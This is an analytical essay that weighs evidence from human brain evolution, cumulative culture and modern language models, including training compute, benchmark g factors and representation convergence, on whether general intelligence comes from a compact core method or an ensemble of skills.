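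A late mutation probably did not end this delay. Farming arose separately in at least six regions, and writing in Mesopotamia, China and Central America. The ancestors of these peoples had separated tens of thousands of years earlier, so those ancestors probably already had the mental capacity to farm and write. They may have lacked a stable climate, a large enough population or the knowledge built up by earlier generations.

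Researchers disagree about whether hominin brains grew gradually or in jumps. Tattersall and colleagues think most increases came when new species appeared, with long periods of little change in between. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls and found that, after allowing for body size, brains had grown gradually within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. One would expect gradual growth from a blind search if each small enlargement brought a benefit. Püschel and colleagues got much the same result with several classifications of the skulls, which they tried because a jump between two species looks like growth within one if researchers give both the same name.

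Brain size alone does not explain toolmaking. The first stone tools appeared without any clear increase in brain volume. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of only about 430 millilitres. It still made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

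### Yudkowsky's inference from brain size

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks whether an AI that improved itself would keep making large gains, and looks for evidence in the growth of human brains. A brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation allowed the same thinking with 19 per cent, and further thinking were of little use, selection should favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Instead, human brains grew to three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better designs made additional brain tissue more valuable, so the returns on thinking can't have been diminishing sharply. Economists see the same effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total.

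A simple model shows how sharp "sharply" has to be. Let a brain have *N* neurons that each cost *c*, and let a design with efficiency *a* get *aN* units of thinking out of them. If the benefit is *k* times the square root of *aN*, the best size is

*N* = *k*²*a* / 4*c*²

and doubling the efficiency doubles the brain. If the benefit is *k* times the logarithm of *aN*, so that every doubling of thinking adds the same amount, the best size is

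*N* = *k* / *c*

whatever the efficiency. Better designs therefore enlarge the brain only if returns diminish more slowly than a logarithm. If they diminish faster, better designs shrink it.

However, even in the logarithmic case, the brain doubles if the burden of supporting each neuron halves or thinking becomes twice as useful, without any improvement in design. There is evidence that the burden did fall. Key describes how cutting and pounding food with stone tools reduced the need for large teeth, and how guts became smaller about two million years ago, when diets were apparently improving. Cooking, which some human ancestors practised by 780,000 years ago, would have helped further. So the growth of the brain shows that the benefits of extra thinking outweighed the burden at the time, but not that better designs were the reason.

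Yudkowsky argues that human evolution involved improvements in the brain's design, not just its size, because the size of an organ can evolve quickly. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, he thinks, the change would have taken much less than five million years. This is plausible, but human ancestors could also have taken a long time to find enough food to support a larger brain.

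Yudkowsky acknowledges that brain sizes are weak evidence of how large the returns were, partly because the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. He also suggests that returns may have levelled off recently. *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva and colleagues, 2023) found no trend in the absolute brain volume of *Homo sapiens* until about 12,000 years ago, followed by a loss of 100 to 150 millilitres. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, sharply diminishing returns would produce such a loss if designs were still improving.

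The shrinkage is disputed. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski objected that an earlier version of the data included only 23 skulls from the critical period, and that more than half of the 987 skulls came from the last 100 years. DeSilva and colleagues replied with additional skulls and cited nine decades of studies that found a decrease. They make a good case that brains shrank, but the date and cause are much less certain. One possible cause is that bodies also became smaller. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that people in large societies could rely on one another's knowledge, while Tattersall and colleagues suggest that thinking in symbols needs less brain tissue than the older, intuitive kind of thinking.

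Even if Yudkowsky is right about returns, a larger brain could be useful either because it runs one general method on a larger scale or because it holds more of the separate tools in Hanson's toolbox.

### Gains that happen only once

Yudkowsky also warns against crediting brains with everything humans have achieved. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but there are also far more humans, and they can talk. The more of the difference we attribute to population size, speech and writing, the less we can attribute to better brains.

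One answer is that these causes depend on each other. Yudkowsky's imagined defender of intelligence says that if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. But much of the human advantage could have come from crossing a threshold once, since going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little might matter more than all later improvements. Yudkowsky considers this possible but points out that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, although it came long after them.

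Yudkowsky is more sceptical about a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind could think about anything. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With endless time and paper, such a person could calculate every step of a brilliant mathematician's thinking by hand and still not understand the mathematics. He is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed some thresholds, but not that humans have now crossed all the important ones.

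### Methods that people inherit

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in Australia, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it in the way that makes it safe. Their brains were no worse than those of the Yandruwandha, but they didn't know the method of preparation, which the Yandruwandha had learned from earlier generations.

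Many animals learn from one another, so culture in that broad sense is not unique to humans. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* distinguishes this social learning from cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on earlier inventions until the results exceed what any individual could invent. Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities rather than from "innate brainpower". On this view, people seem general because they can draw on a huge stock of methods for particular problems. This resembles the ensemble view, except that no one person knows most of the methods.

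Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date the start of cumulative culture. They counted the steps in 62 ways of making stone tools from 57 sites. To estimate what individuals could do without cumulative culture, they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the work of inexperienced human toolmakers and stones flaked at random (ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). Until 1.8 million years ago, toolmaking took two to four steps. Over the next 1.2 million years, the maximum rose to seven, which individuals could still reach without cumulative culture. Toolmaking clearly exceeded that level only after about 600,000 years ago, when it took up to 18 steps.

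The date is a latest estimate, and the true start may be earlier. The inexperienced toolmakers had modern brains and had grown up among tools, so they may have made more complex tools than an inexperienced *Homo erectus* could. Wood and hide have mostly rotted away, and a stone tool of six steps could still depend on inherited skill. But other evidence also points to this period. Experiments cited in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* suggest that people can't easily learn to make some of these later tools alone or just by watching. Fixing a stone to a handle is especially hard because it requires an adhesive.

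Brains had already grown a great deal by then. Some African skulls from about a million years ago have volumes of around 1,000 millilitres, roughly halfway from *Australopithecus* to the largest *Homo sapiens* average. Cumulative culture can't explain the first half of this growth unless it began much earlier than the tools suggest. It could have contributed to the second half, which fits the faster growth Püschel and colleagues found in later species.

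Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) built a model of how that could work. In their simulations, large brains are a biological burden but can hold more useful knowledge, which individuals acquire by trial and error or by copying others. In most conditions, brains stop growing once the benefit of more knowledge no longer outweighs the burden. In a narrow range of conditions, culture accumulates and favours larger brains, which can then hold still more culture. This requires accurate copying, an environment that rewards knowledge, and ancestors who were already good at learning on their own, so even this cultural explanation depends on individual intelligence to get started. In the formula *N* = *k*/*c*, a growing stock of things worth learning raises *k*, so brains can expand without a better design.

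### Toddlers, apes and cognitive gadgets

Herrmann and colleagues' (2007) comparison of toddlers with apes is the best-known evidence that humans are specialised for learning from others. The children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68 per cent on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children scored about 74 per cent and the apes only 33 to 36 per cent. If humans were born with a better general intelligence, we would expect the children to outscore the apes on both kinds of task.

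This inference has problems. The children dealt with an adult of their own species, while the apes had to interpret the behaviour of another species. The physical tasks may also have been too simple to reveal a difference in memory or reasoning. And two-year-olds are still developing, so an inborn general advantage might appear later.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further than most cultural theorists in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that people learn facts and skills from their culture, and also some of the mechanisms they think with. Her examples include imitation and the ability to work out what others believe, which she thinks children learn much as they learn to read.

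A new sign language in Nicaragua provides some evidence that culture helps people understand what others think. Deaf children began to develop the language in the late 1970s, and at first it had few signs for thinking and knowing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that adults from this first group were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Two years later, the adults had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and they did better. Language helped them, but it doesn't follow that culture created the whole ability, since apes show some understanding of what others know.

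Heyes's theory also explains why early tools changed so slowly. At first, useful skills spread because the families that had them left more children. Deliberate rules about whom to copy, such as "copy the best boat-builder", came later and made skills accumulate much faster. If she is right, the inherited part of human intelligence could have a very short specification, even though an adult's mind contains many separate mechanisms.

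### The case for greater capacity

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that humans differ from other apes mainly in how much information their brains can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human intelligence to a single inborn speciality such as grammar or understanding other minds. Such theories can't explain why people are also better than other apes at many other things, including simple memory tasks.

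A difference of degree, such as in memory capacity, can look like a difference in kind. To notice the repetition in ABAB, an animal has to hold four items in mind, so one that can remember only three cannot discover the rule however long it practises. In a puzzle-box experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages from others, but only children aged three and four learned the third. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this to a limit on how much information the animals could process, because the animals could learn from others when the task was short.

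Human embryos produce cortical neurons for longer than other primate embryos do, so a few genetic changes could have increased the number of neurons without creating any new circuits. Some genes found only in humans affect brain growth, which fits this explanation. But the small-brained toolmakers of Flores are hard for the theory to explain, unless their neurons were unusually dense or well connected.

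Greater capacity, like a larger brain, would help either a compact core or an ensemble. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that people learn mathematics and language, and they consider their theory compatible with cultural accounts that include better memory and learning. Their main disagreement with Herrmann and Heyes is about what selection changed first.

### Pope's argument and the replies

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that culture alone explains the sudden rise in human abilities. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes reach later generations. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over 20 years, compared with one round of natural selection. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in the culture, he concludes, culture advances about 100,000 times faster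 than genes. Progress would therefore have accelerated sharply once people could pass on what they learned, even if brains had improved smoothly.

The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration. Millions of children learn the same words and the same facts about falling objects, so most of their adjustments add nothing new to the culture. But Pope's main point doesn't depend on the exact number, because learning is plainly faster than genetic change.

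Jan Kulveit objects in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that animals already pass on a good deal without genes. Young animals copy their parents, mothers influence their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit asks why other species had not exploited the passing on of learning long before, if it was such an easy gain. Early stone tools support part of this objection. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the dates of Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the skill. Human ancestors seem to have passed it on for about a million years with little improvement, so transmission alone was not enough to improve it much.

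Pope answers that a limited channel gives every generation the same fixed advantage. Progress accelerates only if the stock of knowledge can keep growing. This is a good answer, but it doesn't explain what made continued growth possible in humans. Kulveit suggests that the cause might have been a particular invention, such as language, rather than a greater capacity to copy.

A simple calculation shows how a modest improvement in minds could have started the process. Suppose each toolmaker has five pupils, who each have a 90 per cent chance of learning any given step correctly. For a seven-step tool, 48 per cent of pupils learn the whole sequence, so each toolmaker trains 2.4 new ones on average. For an 18-step tool, only 15 per cent do, so each toolmaker trains an average of 0.75 new ones and the skill dies out. If accuracy rises to 95 per cent, each toolmaker trains about two others to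 make the 18-step tool, and the skill survives. Better memory, better teaching or a few useful words could each have the same effect.

Culture and intelligence are hard to separate as explanations because someone has to invent each improvement, and others have to understand it well enough to repeat it. Chimpanzees raised by people and taught to communicate have learned up to a few hundred signs or symbols, but none has learned algebra. Conversely, no one has reinvented modern mathematics from scratch in one lifetime.

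Pope concludes from his argument that human history is not a precedent for a sudden jump in AI abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress, people would surely have treated that as evidence, so the fast rise must count too. Pope answers that an event favours a theory only if the theory makes it more likely. By the same rule, the Moon landing doesn't favour a compact core over an ensemble of narrow methods if cumulative culture would have made the landing just as likely with either.

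### Observations that could separate brains from culture

The puzzle-box experiment could be more informative if researchers varied the number of stages and whether anyone demonstrates the solution. If humans mainly have greater capacity, young children should outperform apes by a wider margin as the number of stages grows, even when they work alone. If humans are mainly better at learning from others, the gap should be small without a demonstration and large with one. The existing experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the task that only the children mastered was both long and socially learned.

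Researchers could also ask groups of adults to develop an unfamiliar technology over many "generations", replacing one member at a time. If progress comes mostly from inherited methods, it should depend more on group size and how well members communicate than on their individual reasoning scores. A cultural explanation of generality would look weaker if progress depended mostly on the best individual reasoners.

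Knowing when genetic variants spread would help too. If variants that improve learning spread shortly before tools became more complex, that would suggest a change in brains was responsible, whereas variants that spread afterwards would look like adaptations to culture. However, according to Key, almost no DNA survives from the African Stone Age.

*Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago and had a brain of around 510 millilitres, could provide another test. No one has yet linked any tools to it. If archaeologists found that it regularly made tools that took 15 or more steps to produce, that would greatly weaken the argument that cumulative culture needs a large brain.

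## What trained AI systems add to the evidence

Every person gets both an evolved brain and a culture, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. Large language models, which are programs trained to predict text, get the culture without the evolved brain. They can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems. Their training, like natural selection, is a search that produced broad ability without any understanding of what it was producing, although the two searches work very differently.

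### How gradient descent differs from selection

A language model is a neural network with billions of parameters, which start at random values. During training, a program feeds the model text and measures how badly it predicted what came next, a quantity called the loss. The program then calculates, for every parameter at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. This method is called gradient descent. For example, suppose a model has one parameter *w*, predicts 2*w* where the right answer is 6, and uses the squared error as its loss. At *w* = 1, the loss is 16 and its slope is −16. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from *w* moves it to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76.

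Natural selection, unlike gradient descent, has no slope to follow. A mutation is a step in a random direction. In a network with a billion parameters, a small random step typically changes the loss only about 1/32,000 as much as an equally long step straight down the slope, and half of random steps increase the loss. Calculating the slope takes only about twice as much computation as running the network. Gradient descent isn't strictly a blind search, because it doesn't try out variants and keep the better ones. But it has no foresight either, because the slope shows only what would help right now.

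A second stage of training, reinforcement learning, is closer to blind search. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained the drawback in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and in the simplest version it learns nothing until then. This is the twenty-switch problem again, and Sutskever's remedy, also familiar, is a "value function" that estimates along the way how well the attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can tell that the move was bad without finishing the game.

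Gradient descent also avoids the genomic bottleneck, because it changes the network itself and developers can copy the result in full. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 is 350 gigabytes, about 450 times the capacity of the human genome. It is as if an animal could pass its adult brain on to its offspring. Sutskever thinks pretraining, the first stage of training, is an attempt to do the work of both evolution and childhood.

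The largest difference between evolution and the training of language models may be that the models learn from human text, which Sutskever calls "the whole world as projected by people onto text". A model that learns to predict the next line of a worked solution picks up methods that took mathematicians centuries to develop. Language models are built very differently from human brains, but they learn from what people have written, whereas octopuses evolved their abilities separately from ours. The models' skill at algebra is therefore no evidence that a search without human teachers would have found algebra.

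### Comparing the cost of the two searches

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to rerun the evolution of nervous systems. They assumed that about 10^19 insects are alive at any time, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10^25 neurons. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real time. Simulating each neuron takes from about one operation per second of simulated time, in models that lump many neurons together, to about 10^10 in very detailed models.

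Shulman and Bostrom give a result of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one doesn't, because 10^25 × 10^9 × 1 is 10^34. To get 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to require only a thousandth of an operation per second, which is less than any of the models they mention require.

These are rates that must be sustained for a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, whereas estimates for AI training are usually totals. In a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated the total for evolution at about 10^41 operations, based on 10^25 operations per second over 10^16 seconds. This nearly matches the corrected lower figure from Shulman and Bostrom, though both depend on rough guesses about how many small animals have lived and how much their neurons compute.

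For comparison, most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models.

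| Process | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Evolution of nervous systems, Shulman and Bostrom, corrected lower figure | 3 × 10^41 |
| The same, upper figure | 3 × 10^51 |
| Evolution of nervous systems, Cotra | 10^41 |
| Most Claude models of 2026, Kaplan | Under 10^26 |

Evolution used at least 10^15 times as much computation as training the largest models did, and the factor would still be at least 10^14 if the models had used ten times as much. Engineers can therefore produce broad ability with far less computation than evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a century of improvements in computer speed would not be enough to rerun evolution by brute force, but engineers did not need to rerun it. On this point, Chalmers was right that people could be much faster than evolution.

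The gap is much weaker evidence of how simple intelligence is. Most of evolution's computation went on insects, and hardly any of the selection among them was for intelligence. Predators, parasites and the energy a brain needs all hindered selection for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought a sensible engineer could avoid many of these inefficiencies, but that no one knew whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The gap of 15 orders of magnitude falls within that range.

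The training figure also leaves out the thinking that went into the text. If simulating a neuron takes 1,000 operations per second, as in the simplest models of single neurons, a human brain performs about 10^14 operations per second, or roughly 10^23 in thirty years. A training run of 10^26 operations then uses as much computation as a thousand such lives. But some 100 billion people have lived, and their thinking comes to about 10^34 operations, a hundred million times the training run. Only a small part of that thinking was written down, but the models started from its best results. The training figure also excludes the thinking of the engineers who designed the networks and the experiments that failed.

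### A general factor in benchmark scores

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Researchers have treated the models as test subjects and looked for a *g* factor.

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that three statistical components captured about 97 per cent of the variation in the benchmark scores of public language models. They used these components to predict how models would do on other tasks. Later analyses found one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. That corresponds to correlations of more than 0.7 between benchmarks, compared with about 0.3 between human mental tests.

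The strength of the factor is partly an artefact of who takes the tests. If children aged five to fifteen took the same tests in arithmetic, vocabulary and drawing, their scores would correlate strongly, mostly because older children do better at everything. Collections of language models have the same problem, since they mix small old models with large new ones. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor largely reflects model size. A statistical model that separately accounted for size fitted the scores better, without requiring the dominant factor. It also predicted results on unfamiliar tests more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method.

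Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that models learn from overlapping collections of text and that developers aim for high scores on well-known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together without a shared mechanism. Krakauer also found that the general factor explained less of the variation in later models' scores. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, it explained 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks. Among models released after September 2024, when developers began training them to reason at length before answering, it explained 64 per cent. Krakauer interprets this drop as specialisation beneath a general factor.

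That reading needs more data, because the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Random scores for four models on four tests would, on average, give a first factor that explained about 60 per cent of the variance.

Model size complicates the measurement of separate abilities, but it is relevant to the compact hypothesis. Making a network larger and training it on more text improves its law, chemistry and French, with no separate design work for each. A single method would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would an ensemble that learned each subject separately, because more text includes more law, chemistry and French. The scores do support a short specification, since one training recipe covers all these subjects.

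Researchers can't tell from the scores how a network is organised inside, as Kumar and colleagues showed with the two skulls. To find out, researchers have to compare the networks themselves.

### Whether different networks converge

A neural network internally turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Similar inputs usually get similar lists, so the representations form a kind of map. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that the maps of different networks become more alike as the networks improve, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They argue that this happens because pictures and text both record the same world, and good learners recover its structure.

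Huh and colleagues tested this on about a thousand Wikipedia pictures with captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures on an image network's map and the ten nearest captions on a language model's map, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. The lists overlapped more for better language models, but the highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 matches, so the agreement is real, but the maps are still far from the same. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

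A stronger result for text came a year later. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one model's representations into another's without showing it the same text in both. This would almost certainly fail if the two models' representations had unrelated structures. But the models had all learned from human writing, so the result can't show whether the shared structure comes from the world or from what people write about it.

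In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues objected that larger networks can score as more similar on these measurements merely because they are larger. When they corrected for this using shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the maps disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Even that agreement may be coarse, because in a collection of a thousand pictures, the neighbours of a spaniel may simply be the other dogs. Two networks could then have the same neighbours for a spaniel even if they represent spaniels differently.

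A modest version of the hypothesis has therefore held up. Networks with different training learn some of the same regularities, which is good evidence that those regularities are real. It is weaker evidence for a single method of thinking, because two networks could both represent dogs as similar to wolves but use that information in different ways. Most of these networks also have similar designs and learned by gradient descent, so they may agree partly because they share an inductive bias.

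### Ability that comes in patches

If one compact method produced everything a language model does, its abilities should be more even than they are. Sutskever told Patel that when he asked a model to fix a bug, it introduced a second one, and when he pointed that out, it brought back the first. Yet the same models did well on very hard tests. He was describing the models of 2025, and newer ones may not fail in this way.

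His explanation probably isn't. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student, because companies collect every competition problem they can find, generate more, and train on all of them. Developers also choose reinforcement learning tasks partly with benchmarks in mind.

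Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between performance on tasks with easily checked answers and performance on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which tested AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks with a computer. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors firmly rejected the results.

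Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them hard to please. Many competent human researchers would also make no progress in six days. AI agents can also complete some long, messy tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed a person's help once, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details.

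The gap between AI systems' strengths and weaknesses follows the training signal. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can for a proof or a piece of code, and nobody has an automatic check for whether a research question is worth asking. Skill at the first kind of task has apparently not carried over fully to the second. This is evidence against a single finished method that handles every domain equally well. It is weaker evidence against a single *learning* method. Human chess champions are not noticeably good at choosing research questions either, and a learner that gets useful feedback in only some subjects will become uneven whatever its design.

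### Sutskever's argument from recent inventions

Sutskever thinks models' abilities are uneven because they generalise "dramatically worse than people". A thirteen-year-old has heard or read roughly 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words. Teenagers know far less than the models, but Sutskever thinks they understand what they know more deeply and avoid mistakes that the models make.

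One explanation is that evolution gave people a head start. He accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is so good. He says that when he was five and loved cars, he could probably already recognise them well enough to drive.

Mathematics and programming hardly existed until recently, so evolution can't have prepared anyone for them specifically. He argues that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, the advantage probably doesn't come from complicated inherited knowledge. Instead, he says, people "might have just better machine learning, period". He takes this as proof that a better learning method exists and that engineers could find it.

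Sutskever adds a new comparison to the argument from evolution. Earlier versions relied only on the fact that people can do algebra. He observes that people learn it from far fewer examples than AI models that also become good at it. A large memory for worked solutions can't explain this difference, because the models have that and people don't.

But even if people inherit no knowledge of mathematics, it doesn't follow that they have a better learning method. They may learn mathematics with inherited circuits for space, quantity and cause, much as they read with circuits that once recognised objects. Those circuits would be inherited knowledge in Sutskever's sense, even though no ancestor did algebra. Teachers and textbooks also present mathematics in an order that suits human minds. And "reliably" overstates how well people learn it, since many leave school unable to do much algebra.

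The contrast between knowledge and method is also less sharp than it sounds, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner improves only when its inductive bias better matches the world. If Sutskever is right, people inherit a bias broad enough to help with both tracking an animal and debugging a program. Koenigshofer's mechanisms for similarity and causality would fit that description, as would a single learning rule.

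Sutskever gives emotions as an example of something inherited that is simple and works almost everywhere. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions act as a value function built in by evolution, which tells people how they are doing long before the final result is in. He thinks emotions still serve people well in a world very unlike the one they evolved in because they are not very sophisticated. Such a value function would supply the criterion of success that Tooby and Cosmides found missing from general learners, and it would be a part of human intelligence separate from the learning method.

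He also mentions that individual neurons may do more computation than people assume. This would weaken his case, because some of the human advantage would then come from better hardware.
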